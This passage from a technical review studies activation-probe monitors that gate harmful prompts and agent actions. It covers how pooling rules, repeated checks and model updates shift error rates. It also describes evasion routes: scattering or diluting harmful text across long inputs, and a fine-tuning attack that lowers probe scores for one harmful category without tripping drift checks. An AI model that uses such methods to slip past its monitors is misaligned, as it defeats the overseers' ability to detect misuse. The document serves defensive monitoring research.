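The combination performed best on familiar data but worse than class means alone on the three hard unseen benchmarks. Class means had an advantage only on those three. Averaged over all seven unseen benchmarks, the logistic boundary had a slightly higher AUROC than class means (0.882 against 0.874).

Sim and Park also compared the kinds of information a detector can use from the sequence of layers. A detector that used only the position of the activations, meaning which side of the boundary they were on and how far away, had an AUROC of 0.898 across the seven unseen benchmarks. Adding movement between layers didn't improve it, and movement towards the harmful side alone gave only 0.795. A prompt's position across many layers is therefore the signal that transfers best, and a gate gains little from tracking how that position changes from one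 layer to the next.

Fomin's results are a reason not to replace logistic probes with class means everywhere. A related method, which measures a prompt's distance from each class average and adjusts for the spread of the data, averaged 76.0% accuracy on unseen datasets, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. It caught more of AdvBench's direct requests (94.4%, compared with 90.8%) but fell furthest behind on instructions hidden in other text. On LLMail, a set of email injections, it caught 34.0% of the attacks, while logistic regression caught 71.4%.

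But the distance-based method also had a lower FPR on all five harmless datasets (for example, 7.3% versus 17.4% on the Enron emails). It was the more lenient gate overall, so this may account for some of the attacks it missed. Comparing the two methods at the same FPR would show how much of the difference remains.

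## Long inputs and repeated checks

A gate calibrated on short prompts can fail on long ones even if people ask for the same things. The pooling rule, which combines all the token values into one score, mostly determines whether the gate misses more harmful inputs or raises more false alarms. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long document, while taking the maximum can let one odd token among thousands trigger a false alarm. In Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini, an averaging probe missed 99% of long attacks, and a probe that used maxima flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. False alarms also add up when a gate checks a conversation or an agent's task many times.

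### How pooling affects each error

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the probe's values for the $n$ tokens of a prompt. Mean, maximum and rolling-window pooling give the scores

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j, \qquad \max_{j}\, z_j, \qquad \max_{t \ge w}\; \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} z_j.$$

Rolling-window pooling averages every run of $w$ neighboring tokens and takes the highest average.

Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful request has a value of 4, ordinary code tokens have a value of −2, and the threshold is 0.

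| Prompt | Mean | Maximum | Highest 10-token average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The harmful request alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The same request in a prompt of 10,000 tokens | −1.97 | 4 | 4 |
| 10,000 harmless tokens, one with a value of 5 | −2.00 | 5 | −1.3 |

The mean misses the request in the long prompt, and the maximum flags the harmless code. Only the rolling window gets all three right.

If a harmful passage with average value $\mu_1$ fills $k$ of the prompt's $n$ tokens and the rest average $\mu_0$, the mean is $\mu_0 + \frac{k}{n}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$. As the prompt grows and the passage stays the same length, the mean approaches the score of a harmless prompt.

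Length also affects false positives under mean pooling, because averages over more tokens vary less. If token values were independent and normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless 100-token prompts would flag almost no harmless 1,000-token prompts, while one that flags 1% of the 1,000-token prompts would flag 23% of the 100-token prompts. Real text may behave differently, because the average token value can also change with length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) includes this effect in its analysis of detectors for AI-written text. For its detector, a threshold set on long texts was too strict for short ones, the opposite of what the change in spread alone would produce.

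Under maximum pooling, every extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in 100,000 crosses the threshold and tokens are independent, the gate flags 0.5% of harmless 500-token prompts and 99.99% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. Neighboring tokens tend to have similar values, so the false alarm rate actually rises more slowly with length.

A rolling window reduces the effect of a single odd token, but the gate still takes the maximum over nearly $n$ windows, so its false positive rate also grows with input length. An attacker can evade the gate by scattering harmful words so that no window contains many of them.

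Attention pooling, another common rule, takes a weighted average in which the probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight. It can also dilute an attack in a long prompt. If each of the 50 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they have 99% of the total weight in a 500-token prompt but only about 5% in a 900,000-token prompt.

Maximum pooling can still be the better way to rank long texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares pooling rules for detecting false statements in a model's answers. On Mistral-Nemo, the maximum's AUROC was 8.1 points higher than the mean's when answers were limited to 256 tokens, and 12.1 points higher when the limit was 1,024. But a threshold set on short texts may not suit long ones, even if the maximum ranks the long ones well.

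### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues tested these pooling rules with probes that detect cyber misuse from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. They left out long prompts because the activations would not fit in their hardware's memory. Training one attention probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much. They then set each probe's threshold with their weighted-cost rule, using only short validation prompts.

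The researchers made long harmless prompts by adding related GitHub repositories to users' coding questions until each prompt was close to the model's length limit. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For long attacks, they placed a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. They also generated conversations about cybersecurity, some of which gradually became malicious.

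| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 9.8% |
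| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Comparing the two linear probes best isolates the effect of pooling, because the researchers trained both the same way and changed only the pooling afterwards. Replacing the mean with the maximum of a running average cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%, but raised the false positive rate on harmless long prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%. In multi-turn conversations, the same change cut misses from 63.3% to 5.4% but raised the false positive rate from 8.2% to 75.4%.

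The MultiMax probe has several scoring units, called heads, and adds together each head's maximum score over the tokens. With 20 heads, it missed no long attacks but flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks less weight, which favored stricter thresholds, it still flagged 23.4% of the harmless long prompts. With the same weighting, the mean-pooled linear probe missed every long attack.

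The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest one. It was the only probe in the table with low error rates on both kinds of long prompt. However, these long attacks may have been unusually easy for it because each request was not split up across the prompt.

Kramár and colleagues' attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed 87.9% of the attacks. These results contradict a passage where they write that attention pooling flags too many long prompts.

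The prompted language models also varied on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones. *LongGuard* (2026) tested text-based guard models on inputs lengthened with harmless filler. As inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens, the guards' detection rate on unsafe inputs fell from 76% to 25%. When the harmful text was repeated throughout the input instead, detection at 32,000 tokens was 42 percentage points higher, so dilution caused more of the loss than length itself. Accuracy on safe inputs fell by only 1.3 points on average, so a developer who tested only harmless long documents would have noticed little change.

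The multi-turn results are less encouraging than the long-prompt ones. The selected probe missed about a quarter of the attacks and flagged 11.5% of the harmless conversations. The reported percentages fit a test with 259 attacks and 61 harmless conversations, so the probe would have flagged 7 of the 61, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 22%. The long-attack test was apparently small too. Its miss rates all fit multiples of 1/231, so the selected probe's 3.0% miss rate would be 7 of 231 attacks, with an interval of roughly 1% to 6%.

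The choice of probe is also uncertain. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. When they resampled these training runs, the selected design beat one found by AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, only 51% of the time. They warn that their error bars are too wide to recommend a single design. They also compared the designs on the test data before selecting one, so its test results may be slightly optimistic.

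### Keywords in long expert conversations

A long technical conversation gives a probe many chances to react to an alarming word. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that maximum-style pooling lets a few such words dominate the score. They average the values in 16-token windows, then train the probe on the mean of the $K$ highest window averages $\bar z_t$:

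$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t \in \text{top } K} \bar z_t, \qquad K = 8.$$

They also add a training penalty for uneven window scores in harmless exchanges. At a false positive rate of 1%, they report a 35.6% relative increase in detection rate over strong existing probes that score text as it arrives.

The eight windows provide less protection than eight independent windows would, because neighboring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. One extreme token raises 16 windows at once, and those windows can fill all eight places. He and colleagues acknowledge that their probe still does worse on long, harmless conversations full of technical terms. They also expect that attackers could add harmless text to dilute the signal.

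### The alarm unit

A false positive rate (FPR) is hard to interpret unless readers know whether it is measured per token, per message, per conversation or per whole agent task. If one alarm ends a conversation, the relevant FPR is the share of harmless conversations with at least one alarm.

Suppose a gate checks a harmless conversation $n$ times, and each check has probability $p$ of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, all of them stay silent with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

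$$\text{FPR per conversation} = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

At 5% per check, this gives 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty.

In practice, checks on the same conversation are rarely independent. An alarm at any one check is enough to flag the conversation, so its FPR is at least $p$. It can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for the separate checks. As Gao points out, the general bounds are therefore

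$$p \;\le\; \text{FPR per conversation} \;\le\; \min(1,\, np).$$

If a gate checks a conversation ten times with an FPR of 5% per check, the FPR per conversation is between 5% and 50%. It is 5% if the same conversations trigger false alarms at every check, and 50% if no conversation triggers more than one. More data on single messages can't show where in this range the gate's rate falls.

Repeated checks can also raise the detection rate. If a conversation contains ten harmful messages and the gate independently flags each with probability 30%, it flags at least one 97% of the time. If only one of the ten messages is harmful, checking the other nine adds little useful detection, but checking every message still increases false alarms on harmless conversations.

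In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested text-based guard models that reread a response after every sentence. On one test set, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen had an F1 score of 95.3% on complete responses (F1 combines precision and detection rate). When it checked after every sentence, its false positive rate was 45.4%, counting any safe response it flagged at least once. Some of these errors probably come from judging unfinished text.

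*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports that, in a test of multi-turn jailbreaks, one classifier with a fixed threshold flagged at least one turn in every harmless conversation. It also flagged every jailbreak, so it could not distinguish the two kinds of conversation. The paper's own detector flagged 51% of harmless conversations when it read each turn alone and 22% when it also read the user's earlier turns. Reading the earlier turns also lowered its miss rate from 6.3% to 4.2%.

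A developer can account for repeated checks by recording the highest score in each harmless conversation and setting the threshold from those scores. *E-valuator* (2025) uses this method for agents, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) likewise counts any alarm during a safe sequence as a false alarm. The method requires conversations to be independent of each other, but not the checks within them. Two hundred conversations of 50 messages each therefore provide 200 calibration points, not 10,000.

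The threshold depends on how long the calibration conversations were. If each message independently has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm, about 1% of harmless five-message conversations trigger one, compared with 9.5% of harmless 50-message conversations. A gate that met a 1% target on five-message conversations would therefore exceed that false-alarm rate if users started having longer conversations.

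Length can also make a monitor look better than it is. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied responses that fall into endless repetition. All of these responses reached the 4,096-token limit, so a rule that checked only length had an almost perfect AUROC, even though it could never warn before the repetition began. They also tested activation probes, with thresholds that allowed an alarm on at most 5% of normal validation responses. The median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition started on two of the three models, and after it started on the third. A gate that has to stop harmful output needs an early alarm, and a detection rate per response does not measure how early the alarm comes.

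### Gao's tests on four benchmarks

Gao tested whether activation monitors with a high AUROC produce usable alarms when the alarm unit and threshold stay fixed. The monitor predicts whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation on Models Under Pressure, and whether a language model will refuse a request on LASR. AgentDojo tests whether an agent obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. ST-WebAgentBench tests whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task.

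Gao set certified thresholds at 95% confidence for FPR targets of 5% and 10%. The calibration units in this table are those without the event the monitor predicts.

| Benchmark | Alarm unit | Calibration units | AUROC | FPR and detection, 5% target | FPR and detection, 10% target |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Models Under Pressure | One prompt | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
| LASR | One request | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
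| AgentDojo | One case, ten attempts | 100 | 0.803 | 0.0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | One task template | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

None of these monitors reached the 80% detection rate that Gao required in advance, though for different reasons. On Models Under Pressure, detection fell short partly because the calibration set had only 69 units. With a set that small, the certified threshold for a 5% target is the largest calibration score, which has an average false positive rate of only 1.4%. Combining the activations with features of the text raised detection to 64.2% at the 5% target and 74.2% at the 10% target.

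LASR had enough calibration units, but the scores of the two classes overlapped too much to meet the 5% target. Of the 969 test requests, 207 had also appeared in the benchmark's training data. On the remaining 762, detection was similar, at 70.7% and 76.6%.

Gao also retrained the LASR probe to rank requests well at low FPRs. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% FPR target, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who chose between these probes by AUROC would have picked the worse one for this target. The result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. A version aimed at the 5% target reduced detection to 57.4%.

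On AgentDojo, the agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted towards the FPR if at least one attempt was safe, and it was a false positive if any safe attempt raised an alarm. The monitor in the table, which reads the activation at the last token, produced false positives in 14 of 75 such cases (19%), against a target of 10%. The earlier beta-binomial check showed that sampling error is unlikely to explain the excess.

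A second AgentDojo monitor averaged the activations over all tokens. It had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at the 5% target it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once, and at the 10% target it detected four. The threshold for the 5% target was the second largest of 100 case maxima, so two cases with high-scoring safe attempts were enough to raise it above the scores of all 38 harmful cases.

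The number of attempts per case also affected the FPR. Gao recalculated it for a monitor that combines activations and text, setting a new threshold each time. At the 10% target, the monitor's FPR was 11.8% with one attempt per case, 10.6% with five and 20.0% with ten. The 18.7% figure is therefore not a suitable estimate for an agent that tries each task once. It also doesn't apply to a system that stops the agent at the first alarm, since the later attempts would never happen.

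Calibration failed on ST-WebAgentBench. Its test set contained 2,237 scored browser steps, but many shared a task template and were not independent. The 23 independent harmless templates left for calibration were too few to certify either threshold, so the monitor abstained, as described earlier.

The AgentDojo results are very uncertain. Gao required at least 40 harmful cases but got 38, and so labels the evidence insufficient. Even with no detections among 38 cases, the true detection rate could be as high as 9%. The experiment also used only one attack and one agent model, and every detection at the 5% target came from the Slack tasks, one of AgentDojo's four groups.

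*CURA* (2026), another study of agents, also found that a threshold set on whole tasks can fail after a shift. It certified alarms for agents that operate a computer, counting at most one false alarm per task. When a stronger model took over the planning, the monitor's AUROC was 0.717 and its false-alarm rate tripled.

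## When the monitored model is updated

A gate's error rates can change when a developer replaces or retrains the language model, even if the prompts stay the same, because the probe's weights were fitted to the old model's activations. Shire and Kim set a threshold that flagged 1.01% of harmless prompts on the base model Mistral-7B. The same threshold flagged 15.12% of them on the chat version. The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.006, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have seen almost no change.

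### Why the scores move

If an update changes an activation by $\delta$, a linear probe's value for it changes by

$$w \cdot \delta = \|w\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the probe's weight vector $w$. A change at right angles to $w$ has no effect on the score. If $\delta$ is the same for every prompt, all scores rise or fall together. If it varies between prompts, the spread of the scores can change too.

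Several kinds of update change activations. Fine-tuning trains the model further, often through a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter. A new release can change all the weights and some of the model's settings. Quantization rounds the weights to save memory. A new chat template changes the text around the user's message, such as role markers and default instructions, so activations can change even if the weights don't.

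Large changes in the activations can leave a probe's ranking of prompts almost intact. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applies probes from four base models, unchanged, to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model distilled from reasoning text written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

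If rotation were the only cause of loss, a probe would keep $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes, or 82% to 86% for the distilled models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to their weight vectors. But the threshold transferred less well than the ranking. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models.

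### Tests on 16 public updates

Shire and Kim measured how 16 public updates changed the error rates of an unchanged gate. They trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and chose the layer that gave the best AUROC on the old model. They then set the threshold for an FPR of 1% and ran the same test prompts through the old and new models.

They tested two of the updates on two datasets, which gave 18 combinations of update and dataset. Because a threshold set on a finite sample varies by chance, they trained five versions of each probe and redrew the split between calibration and test prompts 1,000 times. The FPR ratio in this table, which shows 8 of the 18 combinations, is the average of the new FPR divided by the old one. (For the first row it is 17.4, although the average rates of 15.12% and 1.01% differ by a factor of 15, because an average of ratios is not the ratio of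 the averages.)

| Update | Phase | FPR ratio | Detection before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 1 | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 1 | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1 | 1.6 | 37.1%, 42.7% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 1 | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
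| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first chat stage | 2 | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last chat stage | 2 | 1.06 | 83.1%, 83.5% | 0.986, 0.986 |

In the first phase, the gate failed closed in 8 of 9 combinations, meaning its false positive rate at least doubled. In the second phase, it failed closed in 2 of 9 combinations and failed open in one. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18 combinations.

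Detection rose in all ten combinations that failed closed, because the scores of harmful prompts rose as well. The gate became stricter but not much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Only the gate on Mistral-7B-Instruct failed open. After the model was updated from v0.1 to v0.2, the gate flagged about one harmless prompt in 2,000 instead of one in 100, and its detection rate halved, although AUROC fell by only 0.004. One case isn't enough to estimate how common this failure is.

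An update can also make a gate flag more prompts of one type while its overall FPR changes little. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the FPR on WildGuardMix was 1.17 times the old rate, but the gate flagged XSTest's alarming-sounding safe prompts 2.2 times as often. A developer whose stored harmless prompts are mostly ordinary would miss this increase.

The failures were not specific to linear probes. When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the network failed closed in 7 of the 9 first-phase combinations.

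### Why the two phases can't be compared

The lower failure count in the second phase could have several causes. All the updates in the first phase start from a base model, and six of the seven turn it into a chat model, while most in the second phase start from a model that already has chat training. The probes also averaged activations over different tokens. In the first phase they used all tokens of the raw prompt. In the second, the chat models received the prompt in their own templates, and the probes used only the user's message. Finally, Shire and Kim chose the second set of updates by a rule fixed in advance, but no written rule survives for the first set.

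The choice of tokens a probe reads may strongly affect how its gate fails after an update. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the templated prompt. The update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then made the gate fail open instead of closed, with an FPR ratio of 0.495 instead of 2.3, and no gate in the repeated phase failed closed. Shire and Kim also reselected the layers for this test, so the token position may not fully explain the change.

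Both second-phase updates that failed closed also changed the template, which is the text around the user's message, so the data can't separate the effect of the new template from that of the new weights.

Two other papers, both anonymous and still under review, suggest, as summarised by Shire and Kim, that the first round of chat training does cause more trouble than later rounds. *The Base Case* (2026) sets thresholds for a 5% FPR and follows them through the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. The thresholds drifted less when the update started from a model already trained for chat. *Fighting the Drift* (2026) compares old probes with newly fitted ones on OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B, and most of the gap between them appeared after the first, supervised stage.

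### Safety training moves harmless prompts too

To control what an update contained, Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral-7B with LoRA adapters. They trained one adapter on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and another on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety examples. After 25 training steps, the highest average FPR at any layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times with the safety data. After 25, 100 and 400 steps, the FPR's distance from its target on a logarithmic scale, averaged over layers, was 5.5 to 5.8 times as large with the safety data as with Alpaca.

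The formula for $w \cdot \delta$ suggests why. After 25 steps with the safety data, the average harmless activation had moved by 51 units (standard deviations of the individual features), with a cosine of 0.041 to the probe's direction, which gives a shift of about 2.1 units towards the harmful side. With Alpaca, the movement was 29 units and the cosine −0.001, so the shift was close to zero. Both movements were almost at right angles to the probe's direction, but the 2.1-unit shift was enough to push many harmless prompts over the threshold. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training raising the probe's harmfulness scores for harmless prompts, though they have not shown that this is the cause.

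The errors were largest after 25 steps with both datasets, although the researchers had predicted that they would grow with training. Each adapter came from a single training run on one model, so another run could give different figures.

### Judging a probe by its AUROC

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested a broader range of updates but measured their effects mainly by AUROC. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks: detecting harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among similar safe ones. Duan included only probes with an AUROC of at least 0.75 before the update. A fall of at least 0.05 counted as a big drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update counted as an operational failure.

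| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quantization, all three types | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the model's weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA trained on a quantized model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Fine-tuning harmed the probes much more than quantization did. Keeping the adapter separate or merging it into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage came from the new weights rather than how the system ran them. The damage also varied by task, with big drops in 57% of tests for personal-information probes and 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to remove personal information, which may have contributed to this difference.

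Duan also reports the detection rate at an FPR of 1%. For the harmful-prompt probes, the median AUROC fell by 0.024 and the median detection rate by ten percentage points, so a small drop in AUROC can mean many missed attacks. The detection rate may be different for a gate that keeps its old threshold, because its FPR may no longer be 1%.

The gate failed in 11 of Shire and Kim's 18 combinations, but none of the 18 counts as a big drop or an operational failure by Duan's criteria. The low failure rate for quantization therefore doesn't show that a gate keeps its FPR on a quantized model. *Frozen Input-Harm Probes under Compression* (2026), another anonymous submission that Shire and Kim summarise, finds that pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, lowered a probe's flag rate at a fixed threshold. It also finds that a probe can keep its AUROC on a compressed model that no longer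 refuses harmful requests.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a similar gap between ranking and decisions after malicious fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, the old probe's AUROC was still between 0.824 and 0.942, but its accuracy at the old threshold was as low as chance (0.5) in some tests.

The studies disagree about how much fine-tuning damages the ranking itself. The median AUROC change in Shire and Kim's LoRA tests was about −0.009, a quarter of Duan's. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found larger losses for standard probes, between 5.1 and 9.7 percentage points according to Shire and Kim. The studies used different models, prompts and training data, and Shire and Kim can't say which difference accounts for the gap. Which tokens the probes read may also contribute. Duan's probes read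 only the last token. When Shire and Kim's second-phase probes did the same, the largest fall in AUROC was 0.048.

When a probe does lose AUROC, the updated model often still contains the information the probe needs. In Duan's tests, new probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained new probes to detect true statements at each stage of OLMo-3's training, and their error was lower after chat training than on the base model. Refitting worked less well in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using probes that tracked facts about the context instead of harmfulness. An unchanged probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a refitted probe's score fell to 0.792, a drop almost half as large.

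Duan also trained a model to predict, before an update, how much each probe's AUROC would change, using features such as the layer, the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. On a type of update missing from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. These predictions could help a developer decide which probes to retest first. But because they are for AUROC and not FPR, a developer who relied on them could give low priority to a gate whose FPR is about to rise 15-fold.

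### The two-moment model

In Shire and Kim's tests, two numbers explain most of the change in FPR: the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. Let these be $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it. The two-moment model rescales each old score $s$ to

$$\tilde{s} = \mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

and counts how many rescaled scores reach the threshold. Because it starts from the actual old scores, it does not assume a normal curve.

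Suppose the harmless scores had a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the update changes these to −3.5 and 1.8 by shifting and rescaling every score. The gate's threshold stays at −0.5. A prompt that used to score −1.2 now scores −3.5 + (1.8/1.5) × 2.8 = −0.14, so the gate flags it. If only the mean had changed, the prompt would score −0.7 and pass. With both changes, the gate flags every harmless prompt that used to score at least −1.5.

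Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for this model before they computed any second-phase test scores. They then tested it at seven layers for each of the nine updates, 63 cases in all. The modelled change in FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 cases (90.5%). A model that used only the change in the mean was within the same factor in 73% of cases.

The 90.5% figure overstates how well the two-moment model accounts for changes in the FPR. In 41 of the 63 cases the FPR changed by less than a factor of 1.5, and predicting no change would have been right in all of them. In the 22 cases where the FPR moved further, the two-moment model was within the limit in 17 (77%), compared with 9 for a model that used only the change in the mean. The two-moment model also explains the changes only after the fact, since it uses the new scores of the same prompts whose FPR it reproduces.

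### Checking a gate after an update

The estimated-rate check turns the same idea into a test that a developer can run. It takes the means and standard deviations from the stored calibration prompts, which are harmless and need no new labels, and assumes normal curves to estimate how much the FPR has changed at the threshold $T$:

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right)}{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}\right)}.$$

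The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example, the estimated FPR rises from 0.98% to 4.8%, so $G$ is 4.9.

Shire and Kim compared this with other checks at all the layers they had tested in the first phase, 156 cases in total. They call it damage when the false positive rate on separate test prompts at least doubles or at least halves, which happened in about 103 of the cases.

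| Check | Prompts needed | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC rule, from Duan's criteria | Harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | Harmless | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | Harmless | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Harmless | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule flagged only two cases. It cannot detect that both classes have moved relative to the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of harmless scores before and after the update. It finds almost all the damage, but it also flags changes that barely affect the FPR.

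Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the estimate and is easier to explain. The estimate has an advantage when the calibration set is small. With 200 stored prompts and a 1% target, only about two prompts score above the threshold, whereas the estimate uses the mean and standard deviation of all 200. In a test with 200 prompts, the estimate separated damaged from undamaged cases better than the count did. The estimate is less reliable for moderate changes. For the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had few damaged layers, it missed about two thirds of them.

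Comparing the models' activations directly can miss a large increase in the gate's false positive rate (FPR). The gate's FPR tripled between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, even though their activations scored at least 0.993 at every layer on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical.

Shire and Kim also tested an attack by someone who controls the update. They fine-tuned a model to lower the probe's scores for one category of harmful prompts while leaving other scores alone. For one of the three categories they targeted, the attack succeeded in three of five runs. In those runs, detection of that category fell by at least ten percentage points, but neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated-rate check raised an alarm, because the scores for harmless prompts had hardly moved and one category had too little influence on the overall AUROC.

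A test on 47 to 99 labeled harmful prompts per category, none of which the attacker had seen, flagged all three successful runs. Shire and Kim designed this test after seeing the attack's results and did not try an attacker who knew about it. The test also protects only the categories it includes.

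## Recalibrating after a shift and what it cannot restore

A developer can usually return a gate's false-positive rate (FPR) to its target by scoring about a thousand suitable harmless prompts and choosing a new threshold. The new threshold can't make the probe better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the developer can't use harmless prompts to measure how many attacks the gate misses. Improving the probe usually requires labeled examples of the new prompts, including harmful ones. Unlabeled traffic is easier to collect, but the methods that use it depend on assumptions that the developer can't confirm from the traffic.

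### Re-setting the threshold on harmless prompts

After a model update, the developer runs the stored calibration prompts through the new model and applies the quantile rule to the new scores. The probe's weights stay the same. Shire and Kim tested this on the nine combinations of update and dataset in their first phase, using 1,000 harmless prompts and a target FPR of 1%. The average FPR returned to 0.98–1.02 times the target with stored prompts and 0.96–1.02 times with fresh prompts from the same source.

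These are averages over many random samples. Any single reset threshold has the same sampling error as the original, so a developer who needs a ceiling should apply the certified rule to the new scores.

Resetting the threshold also loses the extra detections that came with the extra false alarms. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the new threshold cut detection from 79.1% to 35.1%, slightly below the 39.6% before the update. In the seven combinations that did not involve Mistral, detection after the reset was close to or above its pre-update level.

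The stored prompts work here because only the model has changed, but they can't correct for a change in what people ask. Suppose 950 of 1,000 stored harmless prompts are ordinary, 50 are about computer security, and the ten highest scores all belong to security prompts. A threshold that flags those ten has an FPR of 1% on the stored set. If security prompts grow to 20% of harmless traffic, the gate still flags a fifth of them, so its overall FPR rises to 4%. Recomputing the threshold from the stored prompts would give the same value, because their scores haven't changed.

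*The Base Case*, the anonymous study of training stages, found the same limit in practice. According to Shire and Kim, resetting its threshold restored the FPR only when the harmless prompts came from the population used to validate the threshold. The developer also needs to protect the reference prompts from tampering, since anyone who can alter them can move the threshold.

### Reweighting old prompts to match new traffic

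If the mix of prompts has changed but the stored set still contains every kind, the developer can give more weight to the kinds that have become common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, developed this into weighted conformal prediction. Each stored prompt $x_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_i)},$$

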